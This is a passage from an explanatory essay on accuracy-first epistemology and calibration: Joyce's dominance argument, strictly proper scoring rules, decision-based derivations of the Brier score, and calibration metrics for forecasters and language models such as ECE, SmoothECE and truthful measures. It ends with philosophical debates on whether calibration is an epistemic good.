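whichever it is. If you had a credence of 0.5 in each, your total error would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, again whichever it is. You can therefore know that you would be more accurate with 0.5 and 0.5 without knowing anything about A. Joyce proved that the same holds in general. For any credences that break the rules of probability, there are others that obey them and are more accurate in every possible situation, and credences that obey the rules never have this defect.

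This is a real criticism of the credences of 0.6, and it doesn't depend on anyone's goals beyond accuracy. But it applies to the pair, as inconsistency does to a pair of beliefs, and doesn't show which of the two is at fault. It also doesn't apply to many inaccurate credences. For example, someone with a credence of 0.99 that the Earth is flat and 0.01 that it isn't obeys the rule.

The argument may also have a gap. *Accuracy and the credence-belief connection* grants that the argument succeeds if credences are the only attitudes of this kind, but many philosophers think that people also have full beliefs. If changing your credences could change what you believe, the change might make your credences more accurate but your beliefs less accurate, and the calculation above doesn't count the second effect.

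### Why square the errors?

The absolute-value score adds up the plain distances instead of their squares. On this score, the credences of 0.6 have a total error of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, the same as the credences of 0.5, so neither pair is better. With three propositions, the score gives much stranger results.

Levinstein imagines drawing a ball at random from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. The sensible credence in each colour is 1/3. Whichever ball is drawn, one of these credences will be off by 2/3 and the other two by 1/3 each, for a total error of 4/3. Someone with an absurd credence of 0 in all three colours will be off by 1 on the colour drawn and by nothing on the others, for a total of 1. The absurd credences therefore dominate the sensible ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* points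 out. If the errors are squared, the sensible credences have the lower total, 2/3 compared with 1.

Joyce's argument works only if the measure of error is strictly proper. A score on credences is strictly proper if its expected value, by the lights of any probability, is lowest only when that probability itself is the credence. Suppose that you have a credence of 0.7 in rain, and you use it to work out the average penalty you would expect from various credences:

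| Credence in rain | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

You expect your own credence to do best when errors are squared, but with absolute errors you expect to do better by becoming certain of rain. Levinstein compares this to a paradox, because you would have to say that your credence is 0.7 but that some other credence would be more accurate. Like squared error, the logarithmic score is strictly proper, so it avoids this problem. It is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is the same form as the cross-entropy loss.

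It is less clear that someone who cares only about accuracy has reason to insist on strict propriety. The absolute-value score is an obvious way to measure distance from the truth, and a higher credence in a truth always improves it. Levinstein says that propriety "does not seem to stem from alethic monism on its own". Alethic monism is the claim that accuracy is the only epistemic good. Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew once ruled out the absolute-value score by requiring a measure based on straight-line distance, but according to the encyclopedia, they gave no reason for choosing that distance over others. Pettigrew and Williams later derived strict propriety from a requirement about frequencies.

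Joyce has a more ambitious argument. He says that any credences that obey the rules of probability could be the objective chances in some world. If all you learned was that these were the chances, the only rational response would be to adopt them. So no acceptable measure can make some alternative at least as good in every situation and better in some, because you could then rationally adopt the alternative. A similar argument supports strict propriety.

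Hájek objects that some propositions, such as propositions about the chances themselves, may not have chances. The encyclopedia extends his point to ethics and mathematics. Another objection is that the argument proves too much. Suppose a mischievous god tells you that the only rational response to your evidence is to have certain credences that break the rules of probability. If you should believe the god, the same reasoning would protect those credences from being dominated. Joyce could answer that you should trust such advice only when the credences obey the rules, but this assumes what he set out to prove. His argument also relies on a claim about how to respond to evidence, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't derive strict propriety from accuracy alone.

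### Accuracy and evidence

Nora would have been more accurate with a credence of 0 in red, but that credence would have been irrational. Accuracy-first epistemologists respond by requiring expected accuracy. *Credal accuracy and knowledge* (Siscoe 2022) compares formulations by Joyce, Leitgeb and Pettigrew, and Miriam Schoenfield, and finds that none of them requires people to be as accurate as possible in the actual world. That requirement would force everyone to have a credence of 1 in every truth.

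But expected accuracy is an average over possible situations, so it depends on which situations are included. Leitgeb and Pettigrew include those that are possible for all the person knows. Siscoe objects with the case of a friend who reliably reports hockey scores. Suppose the friend reports a 5–2 result, which is right, and a 2–0 result, which is wrong. You know the first score, so it is correct in every situation you include, and you should be certain of it. You don't know the second, because it is false, so you needn't be certain of it. Yet your evidence for both is equally good, so it seems you should be equally confident in them.

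In *Can All-Accuracy Accounts Justify Evidential Norms?*, Meacham makes a broader case against deriving the rules of evidence from accuracy. He examines arguments, most of them Pettigrew's, for several such rules. Each argument combines a measure of accuracy with a different rule for choosing between credences. The choice rule for probabilism is dominance. The argument for updating on new evidence in the standard way uses the accuracy a person would expect given her earlier credences, counting only situations that fit the new evidence. The argument for matching credences to known chances uses expected accuracy according to the possible chances. The argument for dividing credence equally among the possibilities left open by the evidence uses the worst-case accuracy of each set of credences.

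Meacham argues that these choice rules are plausible only one at a time, and that many of the arguments become incompatible once we repair the rules. To see how the rules could conflict, suppose you know that a coin has a 0.9 chance of landing heads. Given that chance, a credence of 0.9 in heads has the best expected accuracy. But if the coin lands tails, its total squared error for heads and tails is 1.62, whereas a credence of 0.5 has an error of 0.5 either way. The rule about worst cases therefore forbids the credence that the rule about chances requires. One version of the equal-division principle avoids this conflict by applying only to people who have no evidence.

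His second objection is that the arguments may not rest on accuracy alone. Most of these choice rules mention the person's evidence, and Meacham points out that the derivations wouldn't work otherwise. This looks like a serious problem for veritism, because the evidence then enters through the choice rule and not through the value of accuracy. He also argues that justifying rules of evidence purely by appeal to accuracy requires adopting versions of them that many people would reject. Finally, he thinks that even adopting such versions wouldn't work for the rule about matching chances, because that rule gives a special role to propositions about chance, while veritists require measures of accuracy to consider only a proposition's truth value and the credence in it, regardless of its subject.

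Meacham doesn't want to abandon the programme, and describes his objections as a possible "to do" list for its supporters. Despite these objections, the dominance argument still works as a criticism of credences like 0.6 and 0.6. But the objections make it doubtful that accuracy can replace evidential support as a standard. We seem to need both standards, since Nora's credence was inaccurate even though it was exactly what her evidence supported.

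### Is accuracy practical value under another name?

According to *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning*, Joyce stresses that the case for his measures of accuracy is purely epistemic and doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Levinstein derives the same measures from preferences alone, building on a theorem that the statistician Mark Schervish published in 1989.

Suppose Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, she loses 1 unit of value with the umbrella and 4 without it. If it stays dry, she loses 2 with it and nothing without it. She should therefore take the umbrella if her credence in rain is above 0.4. For this decision, it makes no difference whether her credence is 0.41 or 0.99. But other decisions have other thresholds, and she doesn't know which she will face.

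Suppose someone offers Alice a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price chosen at random between $0 and $1. The price is the threshold, since she should buy whenever her credence is higher. If her credence is 0.7 and it stays dry, she will have bought a ticket 70% of the time, at an average price of 35 cents, so her average loss is 24.5 cents. If it rains, she will have turned down a ticket 30% of the time, because it cost more than 70 cents. She misses an average profit of 15 cents on each of those tickets, so her average loss is 4.5 cents.

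The same reasoning works for any credence c. If q is the threshold, and every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then

average cost if the proposition is true = ∫ from c to 1 of (1 − q) dq = (1 − c)²/2

average cost if the proposition is false = ∫ from 0 to c of q dq = c²/2

These costs are half the Brier score, which for a single credence is the squared error. They would equal the Brier score if the ticket paid $2 and the price ranged from $0 to $2.

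If Alice expects the decisions that matter most to have thresholds near 0 or 1, rather than evenly spread ones, the same method can produce the logarithmic score. Levinstein gives the example of the risk that his house will burn down, where the difference between a credence of 0.01 and one of 0.0001 affects how much he would pay for insurance. For rain, most decisions depend on whether his credence is above or below about 0.5, so a different score fits better. Schervish's theorem implies that any weighting that gives some weight to practically all thresholds produces a strictly proper score. Apart from some uninteresting exceptions, every strictly proper score comes from such a weighting.

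Deriving scores from decisions explains strict propriety much better than the appeals to distance did. If you choose by expected value, you expect to do best by acting on your own credence, because acting on any other would lead you to make choices you consider wrong at some thresholds. The absolute-value score can't be derived this way, because it would sometimes reward you for acting on a credence you don't have.

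For this result, Levinstein assumes that people already obey the rules of probability, on the grounds that they would otherwise accept bets sure to lose them money, so his argument isn't a new proof of probabilism. He also assumes that a credence doesn't affect whether the proposition is true, and that people don't value having the credence for its own sake. The last assumption excludes cases like Papineau's John, whose peace of mind depends on thinking he is healthy. If we counted John's peace of mind, a less accurate credence could be worth more to him. So Levinstein has shown that accuracy is what matters for making decisions, but not that it is all that matters to the person who has the credence.

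People's practical ends also have a limited role in his account. They determine how heavily each error counts, so two people could disagree about whether a credence of 0.7 in a falsehood is a serious mistake. But under any weighting that gives a strictly proper score, a credence of 0.7 in a falsehood is worse than 0.6, and the best credence is 0.

Someone who thinks accuracy matters in itself can accept all of this mathematics. The theorem connects accuracy with good decisions, but it doesn't settle which explains the value of the other. Levinstein agrees that there may be a satisfactory account of strict propriety that doesn't mention practical value, although he doubts that anyone has found it. The two sides do disagree about questions that nobody will ever act on, such as Levinstein's example of whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand. On his account, a credence about this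 has hardly any weight, and it would have none if Alice were certain that no decision would ever depend on it. Someone who values accuracy in itself would still call a credence of 0.99 in the wrong answer bad, just as Whiting would object to the visitor's harmless belief about the lawn.

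## How is calibration measured?

Calibration is a property of a set of credences, whereas the Brier score can be calculated for a single one. Suppose two forecasters assess the same 100 claims, 50 of which are true. Forecaster A gives every claim a probability of 0.5. Forecaster B gives 0.9 to 50 claims, 48 of which are true, and 0.1 to the other 50, 2 of which are true. A is better calibrated, even though B knows much more about the claims.

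### Definition, diagram and error

Let p be the probability a forecaster states for a claim, and let y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated if, for every probability v that the forecaster uses,

E[y | p = v] = v

This means that among the claims given a probability of v, the share that are true is also v. A meets this condition, but B doesn't, because 96% of its claims at 0.9 are true and only 4% of its claims at 0.1 are.

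The definition uses only p and y. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "prediction-only access" for measures that need only these two values and not the content of the claims. The definition does not include how the forecaster was trained, so definitional independence holds, although someone still has to choose the claims.

A reliability diagram plots stated probabilities on the horizontal axis against observed frequencies on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. A has a single point, at (0.5, 0.5). B has one point at (0.9, 0.96), above the diagonal, and one at (0.1, 0.04), below it, so B was underconfident in both directions. Meteorologists were tabulating these comparisons by 1920, according to *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024). OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 includes a reliability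 diagram.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σ (n_v / N) × |q_v − v|

Here n_v is the number of claims given probability v, q_v is the share of them that are true, and N is the total number of claims. A's ECE is 0. B is off by 0.06 in both groups, so B's ECE is 0.06.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score instead ranks B above A. A's squared error is 0.25 on every claim. B's is 0.01 on the 96 claims where its forecast was on the correct side of 50% and 0.81 on the other 4, for an average of 0.042.

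To see why the two measures disagree, take a group of claims that all received probability p, and let q be the share that are true. Their average squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency, which measures miscalibration. The second doesn't depend on the stated probability at all. It is small when the group is nearly all true or nearly all false, and largest when the group is half and half. Averaging both terms over the groups gives a decomposition named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy:

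| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | Calibration term | Refinement term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.042 | 0.0036 | 0.0384 |

B could remove the calibration term by reporting 0.96 instead of 0.9 and 0.04 instead of 0.1, which would lower its Brier score to 0.0384. B could work out these values from its own record, without learning anything new about the claims. A can't lower its score just by changing the probabilities it reports, so it could improve only by learning which claims are more likely to be true.

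The logarithmic score, which has the same form as the cross-entropy loss, also splits into miscalibration and refinement. B's average score is 0.193, of which 0.025 comes from miscalibration and 0.168 from refinement. A's is 0.693, all from refinement. A lower loss therefore doesn't guarantee better calibration, because the improvement may come entirely from refinement.

### What goes wrong with ECE

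Suppose A lowers the forecast to 0.49 on the 50 true claims and raises it to 0.51 on the 50 false ones. The change is too small to matter for most purposes, but it raises the ECE from 0 to 0.51, because the claims at 0.49 are now all true and those at 0.51 are all false. The ECE would have risen to 0.49 even if A had instead moved each forecast by 0.01 towards the truth, making every forecast more accurate.

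This discontinuity matters in practice because a neural network's output is likely to be slightly different for every input. Each stated probability then applies to only one claim, so the observed frequency is either 0 or 1. Researchers therefore usually sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of its claims that are true.

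The result then depends on the bins. With ten equal bins, the boundary at 0.5 separates A's forecasts of 0.49 from those of 0.51, and the ECE is 0.51. With eleven, all the forecasts fall into the middle bin, where the average forecast and the frequency are both 0.5, so the ECE is 0. The number of bins can also change comparisons between real models. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared image classifiers that shared one architecture but were trained on different subsets of the training images. Whether the better predictors were also better calibrated by the usual measure depended on whether it used 5 bins or 2,000.

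ECE is also biased upward in small samples, because it uses absolute values, so chance misses in either direction add to it. If A had forecast 0.5 for each of 100 tosses of a fair coin, the forecasts would have been exactly right, but the share of heads would still differ from 0.5 by about 0.04 on average. With ten tosses, the average difference would be about 0.12. Likewise, a forecaster whose 90% and 10% forecasts were exactly right in the long run would still have an average ECE of about 0.03 on two groups of 50 claims, so some of B's 0.06 may be chance.

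Using more bins makes this worse, since each bin contains fewer claims, but using fewer bins lets errors in opposite directions cancel. No number of bins avoids both problems for every data set.

### Distance from calibration and SmoothECE

Błasiok and colleagues thought the field had no agreed measure of how far a set of forecasts is from being calibrated. They define this distance as the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. For A's forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51, the distance is at most 0.01, because moving them all back to 0.5 would make them calibrated. Small changes to the forecasts change this distance only slightly.

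The distance is hard to calculate, however. Finding the nearest calibrated forecasts requires knowing which cases the forecaster could have treated differently, and the pairs of forecasts and outcomes don't contain that information. Even with it, the exact calculation is NP-hard, according to *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026), which means that no known method is fast on all large problems. Błasiok and colleagues look for measures that need only forecasts and outcomes but stay within fixed bounds of the true distance. Ordinary ECE doesn't stay within such bounds, so for people who want to keep using bins, they recommend shifting the boundaries at random and adding the average bin width to the result.

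SmoothECE replaces bins with weighted averages. At each point on the scale, it averages the errors (y − p) of nearby forecasts, giving more weight to the closest ones, and then averages the size of the result over the whole scale. A's errors of +0.51 at 0.49 and −0.51 at 0.51 are so close together that they mostly cancel. Błasiok and Nakkiran set the width of the neighbourhood equal to the resulting calibration error, which fixes both at once, so the width isn't an arbitrary choice like the number of bins. This gives A a SmoothECE of about 0.06 instead of 0.51. Nakkiran and colleagues used SmoothECE to measure the calibration of language models' sampled answers.

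Researchers can estimate the distance from calibration from a sample, but *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) points out that a small distance doesn't guarantee good decisions. For example, A's forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 are almost calibrated, yet someone who acts only on claims A puts above 0.5 would act on all the false claims and none of the true ones. A low ECE does give guarantees to people who act on the forecasts, but researchers often can't estimate it from a sample. The paper proposes a measure that checks calibration over whole intervals of stated probabilities, and shows that it can be estimated and is useful for decisions.

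### Measures that reward misreporting

B's average forecast is 0.5. If B had forecast 0.5 every time, B's forecasts would have matched A's, and the ECE would have fallen from 0.06 to 0. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that, for any forecasts and outcomes, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the ECE. The same holds for smooth calibration error, distance from calibration and the other standard measures they consider.

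A measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the real probabilities gets the lowest expected penalty by stating them. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which the real probabilities lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who states them exactly will almost never use the same number twice, so their unbinned ECE is at least 1/3, while one who always says 0.5 has an ECE close to 0 on a large sample. Developers who choose between versions of a model by ECE may therefore prefer one with cruder forecasts, even if nobody is trying to game the measure.

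Forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast can also reduce their measured calibration error by misreporting later forecasts. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) describe events in blocks of three. In each block, the first event is a fair coin toss, the second never happens and the third always does. An honest forecaster says 0.5, 0 and 1, and accumulates some error because the tosses don't come out exactly even. A strategic forecaster also says 0.5 for the toss. If it lands heads, they say 0.5 again for the event they know won't happen, and if it lands tails, they say 0.5 for the one that will. Exactly half of their 0.5 forecasts then come true, and their ECE is 0.

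Strictly proper scores such as the Brier score avoid this problem by definition, but they don't measure calibration on its own. A's Brier score would stay at about 0.25 however many fair coin tosses A forecast at the correct probability of 0.5. Haghtalab and colleagues instead calculate smooth calibration error on a random selection of the forecasts. A forecaster doesn't know which earlier mistakes will count, so deliberately wrong forecasts cancel them much less reliably. Under this measure, the error from honest forecasting is within a constant factor of the best strategy's error.

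Hartline and colleagues found an exactly truthful measure for forecasts that are all made before any outcomes are known. It divides the scale at a cut point c, adds up the errors on each side, and squares the two totals:

[(Σ (p − y) for p < c)² + (Σ (p − y) for p ≥ c)²] / N²

The measure is the average of this quantity over all cut points from 0 to 1. Its expected value has two parts. The first is 0 when the forecaster states the real probabilities, and the second is the random variation in the outcomes, which no forecast can change. The usual squared version of binned ECE divides each squared total by the number of claims in its bin. This makes the random part larger when the forecasts occupy more bins, and so rewards forecasters for giving every claim the same probability.

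Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no measure can be exactly truthful and also reliably separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters on large samples. Their proof uses unlikely runs of luck. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives heads a probability of 0.5 on each of ten coin tosses, all ten land tails, and the next ten events are certain to happen. If the forecaster keeps saying 0.5 instead of 1, half of the twenty events will have happened and the forecasts will look perfectly calibrated. Such a run of tails has a probability of only 1 in 1,024, and Gokul and colleagues also construct measures for which the advantage of misreporting shrinks extremely fast as the number of forecasts grows. Tests of language models usually use a fixed list of separate questions, so exactly truthful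 measures are available for them.

### The top answer and the whole distribution

A question can have many possible answers, but confidence calibration compares only the probability of the top answer with how often that answer is correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about capital cities, and each time gives 0.7 to its top answer, 0.2 to a second and 0.1 to a third. The top answer is right 70 times, the second is never right, and the third is right 30 times. The model has perfect confidence calibration, but its other two probabilities are badly wrong.

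Full calibration requires that, across all the cases where a model gives the same list of probabilities, each answer is correct as often as its probability in the list. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) explain in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* that this is usually impossible to check, because the number of different lists can grow exponentially with the number of answers, and each list needs enough cases to test it. Classwise calibration is a compromise that checks each answer separately, for example whether Canberra is correct in 20% of the cases where the model gives it 0.2, whatever probabilities the model gives the other cities.

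Nakkiran and colleagues mainly measure confidence calibration, so a model that scores well could still assign poorly calibrated probabilities to its less common answers.

Another approach applies to everything a model writes, including stories and code, where there may be no correct answer. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compare the average negative log probability that a model assigns to text it generates (its entropy) with the average for text that people wrote (its log loss). The model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal, which means it is as uncertain about its own text as it should be given how well it predicts human text. In base models with up to about 70 billion parameters, the entropy per token rose above the log loss as the generated text got longer. For encyclopaedia articles and stories, larger models were hardly better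 than small ones. Cao and colleagues estimate that reducing the error tenfold could take about ten billion times as much data.

This measure compares the model with human writing instead of the truth, so a model could pass it while repeating people's mistakes.

### Which questions, and who marks them?

Suppose a model is 80% confident of every answer on a test. It gets 90% of the trivia questions right and 70% of the arithmetic questions. If the test has equal numbers of each, 80% of its answers are right and its ECE is 0. Its ECE is 0.1 on the trivia questions alone and 0.1 on the arithmetic questions alone. If the test had four trivia questions for every arithmetic question, 86% of its answers would be right and its ECE would be 0.06. The same model can therefore have a low ECE on one test and a higher ECE on another, so a claim that it is well calibrated is incomplete without the set of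 questions.

How the answers are marked matters just as much. If a model's confidence averages 80% over 100 answers and a lenient marker accepts 80 of them, its ECE could be 0. If a stricter marker rejected 15 of those 80 as incomplete, the ECE would rise to 0.15. Mistakes in the answer key also count against the model. If 5% of the answers in the key were wrong, a model that was always right and always 99% confident would look overconfident by 0.04.

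When researchers measure a model's confidence by sampling answers, the result depends on which answers they count as the same. Confidence is lower if "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different answers. Nakkiran and colleagues use a second language model to reduce each sampled answer, and the correct answer, to a short standard form. Their definition of calibration allows any way of grouping answers, and they note that a model may be calibrated under some groupings but not others. The reported calibration error therefore depends partly on how researchers group answers, which has nothing to do with the truth or the training objective.

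### Measures built on decisions

People often want calibrated forecasts because they have to act on them, but the ECE doesn't measure what they might gain or lose. Zhao and colleagues define decision calibration to fix this. Forecasts are decision calibrated for a group of users if the average loss those users expect, based on the forecasts, equals the average loss they actually suffer. It follows that none of these users could have done better by following the decision rule of another user in the group.

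Confidence calibration is the special case of decision calibration for people who choose between giving an answer and saying "I don't know". Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and "I don't know" has a loss of 0.3. Someone using a model should give its answer only if its confidence is above 0.7. If the model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8, the average loss on those answers will be 0.2, as expected. But a doctor choosing between treatments also needs reliable probabilities for the less likely diagnoses, which confidence calibration doesn't guarantee. Full calibration covers every possible decision. Zhao and colleagues show that if users choose from a limited number of actions, a forecaster can achieve decision calibration with a manageable amount of data. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) argues that the computation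 may still be too slow, even for users with only two actions.

U-calibration is for cases where the forecaster doesn't know who will use the forecasts. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) compares each user's results with those they would have got from a forecaster who always states the overall frequency, which is 0.5 for our 100 claims. The U-calibration error is the largest loss from using the actual forecasts instead of that constant one, across all proper scores with values in a fixed range. As with Levinstein's tickets, each such score corresponds to a mixture of decisions with different thresholds.

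Forecasts with a good Brier score can still lose some users money. Suppose Forecaster C gives 0.7 to 50 claims, 30 of which are true, and 0.3 to another 50, 20 of which are true. C's Brier score is 0.25, the same as A's. But someone offered 65-cent tickets that pay $1 if a claim is true would buy them whenever C gives 0.7. Only 60% of those tickets would pay, so the buyer would lose an average of 5 cents per ticket. With A's forecasts, they would have bought none.

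Perfect calibration would protect every user, but Kleinberg and colleagues show that it isn't necessary. For example, forecaster B is miscalibrated, but nobody does worse by following B than by assuming the overall frequency of 0.5. If tickets cost between 10 and 50 cents, B's followers avoid tickets on the claims at 0.1, which hardly ever pay, while people who assume 0.5 buy them. If tickets cost between 50 and 90 cents, B's followers profit from tickets on the claims at 0.9, while the others buy nothing. At any other price, both groups do the same thing.

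B's miscalibration can still cost people money. At a price of 93 cents, people who follow B turn down tickets on the claims it puts at 0.9, but 96% of those tickets pay, so they miss an average profit of 3 cents per ticket. The loss from not replacing one's response to a particular forecast with a better one is called swap regret. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) states that forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if people who choose the best action according to them have no swap regret in any decision. Hu and Wu's Calibration Decision Loss measures miscalibration as the worst swap regret over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1.

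These measures are still open to misreporting. According to *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025), U-calibration can reward forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty. Decision calibration also requires someone to specify which users' decisions count. U-calibration and Calibration Decision Loss don't, because they take the worst case over every decision with payoffs in a fixed range. None of the three uses the training objective, so customers could check whether a model's probabilities had cost them money, however the company had trained it.

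## Does calibration make a credence epistemically good?

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey considered a man who thinks the same way about every yellow toadstool, and asked how confident he should be that a given one is unwholesome. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey answered that the man's confidence should generally equal the proportion that are unwholesome. If he is right, calibration is valuable as well as measurable, and it might play the role for credences that truth plays for beliefs.

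Suppose a forager has picked ten yellow toadstools, seven of which are unwholesome. If he has a credence of 0.7 that each one is unwholesome, his total squared error is 2.1, compared with 2.5 for a credence of 0.5 or 0.9. But if he could tell them apart by smell, he could have a credence of 1 for the seven and 0 for the other three, with no error. Ramsey explicitly assumes that the man will treat all yellow toadstools alike. On that assumption, 0.7 is the best credence to use for all ten, but it isn't the best for any one of them, because 0.8 would be more accurate for each of the seven and 0.6 for each of the other three.

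### An argument for the rules of probability

Bas van Fraassen (1983) and Abner Shimony (1988) treated calibration as a goal of credence and used it to argue for probabilism, the view that credences should obey the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their approach with a coin tossed 1,000 times. A credence in heads on the first toss is calibrated if it equals the share of all 1,000 tosses that land heads. Van Fraassen adds a rule that forbids credences that could never be perfectly calibrated. Credences of 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails break this rule, because the shares of heads and tails always add up to 1. More generally, given certain conditions on which propositions count as similar, credences can match the frequencies in some possible world only if they obey the rules of probability.

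As first stated, the argument rules out too many credences. The share of heads in 1,000 tosses is always a ratio of whole numbers, so a credence of 1/√2 could never match it, and the rule would forbid that credence. Supporters can relax the rule to require only that a credence could come arbitrarily close to calibration. Or they can replace the actual frequency with the one the coin would approach if the tosses went on forever, but it is doubtful that there is any fact about how tosses that never happen would have landed.

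The rule of choice is also hard to defend, because it considers only the best case. Suppose you can take either £99 for certain or a gamble with an unknown chance of winning £100 and otherwise nothing. Taking the £99 rules out the best possible outcome, but it isn't irrational. It is unclear why we should have to leave the best outcome open when choosing credences if we don't when choosing money. Joyce's dominance argument reaches probabilism without this rule, so the case for probabilism doesn't need calibration. That leaves van Fraassen and Shimony's premise that calibration is a goal of credence.

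### Which toadstools count?

We can compare a single credence with a frequency only after we group it with others. Suppose the forager finds a small yellow toadstool under a birch tree. Perhaps 70% of yellow toadstools are unwholesome, but only 40% of small yellow ones and 90% of yellow ones under birches. Credences of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9 would each match one of these frequencies. Philosophers call such a group a reference class, and they call the difficulty of choosing one the reference class problem.

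Van Fraassen and Shimony treat the way propositions are grouped as part of the thinker's state of mind, and don't claim that there is one correct grouping. Van Fraassen thinks that the thinker's credences and the form of the propositions completely determine the grouping. This settles which grouping to use in each case, but it makes the calibration of one credence depend on the others. Suppose two foragers have a credence of 0.7 that the same toadstool is harmful, on the same evidence. The first also has a credence of 0.7 about nine others, and seven of his ten are harmful. The second has a credence of 0.7 about nine others that are all harmless. Only the first forager's credence about the shared toadstool is calibrated. If the second forager has a fault, it is in how he judges toadstools generally.

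Another response is to narrow the class until its members are alike in every relevant respect. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician Dawid doubts that anyone could do this for days of weather, or that different forecasters would agree on the result. If we narrowed the class to a single toadstool, the frequency would be 0 or 1, and matching it would mean being certain of the truth. *The calibration question* (1984) rejects long-run frequency as a way to evaluate the probability of any particular event, and treats calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion.

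### Calibration as an aim

Teddy Seidenfeld and Joyce object that a better calibrated credence can be further from the truth. Suppose the first of the 1,000 tosses lands heads and all the others land tails. A credence of 0.001 in heads on the first toss is then perfectly calibrated, whereas a credence of 0.993 isn't, even though the toss landed heads. Supporters of calibration can reply that this begs the question, because it assumes that credences aim at the truth, which they deny.

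This reply is harder to maintain in a case from Richard Pettigrew's *What is justified credence?* (2018). Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in every proposition she considers and 0.5 in its negation. Exactly one of each pair is true, so she is perfectly calibrated without having investigated any of them. Someone with a credence of 0.99 in a true proposition and 0.01 in its negation is miscalibrated, because everything at 0.99 is true and everything at 0.01 is false. If calibration were the aim of credence, the first person would have fully achieved it and the second would have failed.

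A supporter of calibration could make the weaker claim that it is one good among several. This is consistent with the Brier score, since miscalibration is only one part of the score, and the second person receives a far lower penalty than the first. But calibration then matters as part of accuracy, not as a competing standard.

### Calibration without knowledge

In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) describe an earlier theorem of theirs that makes calibration look even easier to achieve. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated on any sequence of wet and dry days if he learns each day's outcome and chooses some of his forecasts at random.

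A fixed rule wouldn't be enough to guarantee that a forecaster is calibrated. Suppose it rained whenever he gave rain a chance below 50% and stayed dry otherwise. Then it would rain every time he forecast 40% and never when he forecast 60%. But if he picked between 49% and 51% at random, the weather couldn't depend on which one he was about to pick.

Foster and Vohra's proof treats forecasting as a game in which the forecaster tries to keep his calibration error low and Nature tries to raise it. He can use only evenly spaced forecasts, such as 0%, 10% and 20%. If he knew Nature's strategy, including the odds of any random choices Nature makes, he could work out the real probability of rain each day and round it to the nearest permitted forecast. His expected error would then be small over enough days (with steps of 10%, well over a thousand). He doesn't know Nature's strategy, but by the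 minimax theorem, a player in a finite game does just as well by committing to the right random strategy in advance as by responding to the opponent's. Some random strategy therefore keeps his expected error just as low against every possible sequence of weather.

Stricter tests don't solve the problem. Suppose the weather repeats a cycle of two wet days and two dry days. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated overall, and also on odd and even days separately. We could catch him by checking only the days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. But Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that for any countable list of such checks, even one containing every check a computer could carry out, some forecasting scheme passes them all in the long run on every sequence of outcomes. Sandroni also proved that for any test that ends after a fixed number of days, if someone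 who states the real probabilities would almost always pass, an ignorant forecaster can pass just as reliably.

So a forecaster's good record may show only that he adjusted his forecasts to improve it. But he can do this only if he learns the outcomes as he goes along, which someone who answers a hundred quiz questions before seeing any results doesn't. If 90% of the answers he rates at 90% are right, and 60% of those he rates at 60%, he probably has some way of telling which answers are more reliable. Calibration is better evidence of knowledge in these conditions, although he could still be well calibrated if he happened to know what share of his answers were right and gave every answer that probability.

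Poor calibration is more revealing than good calibration. Foster and Vohra quote Philip Tetlock's findings about political and economic pundits. Between 1985 and 2005, optimists gave a 65% probability to good outcomes that happened only 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bad outcomes that happened only 12% of the time. We can see that these pundits were far too confident without deciding which reference class any one forecast belonged to.

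Even an ignorant forecaster's calibrated numbers can be useful. In *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica points out that someone who acts only on a calibrated prediction can't do better than to treat it as the true probability. She still finds calibration unsatisfying, because it leaves out how much the forecaster knows. For example, he might give heads 50% because he has seen thousands of tosses of the coin, or because he has never seen the coin. Both forecasts could be calibrated, but only the first would be based on knowledge of the coin.

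### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

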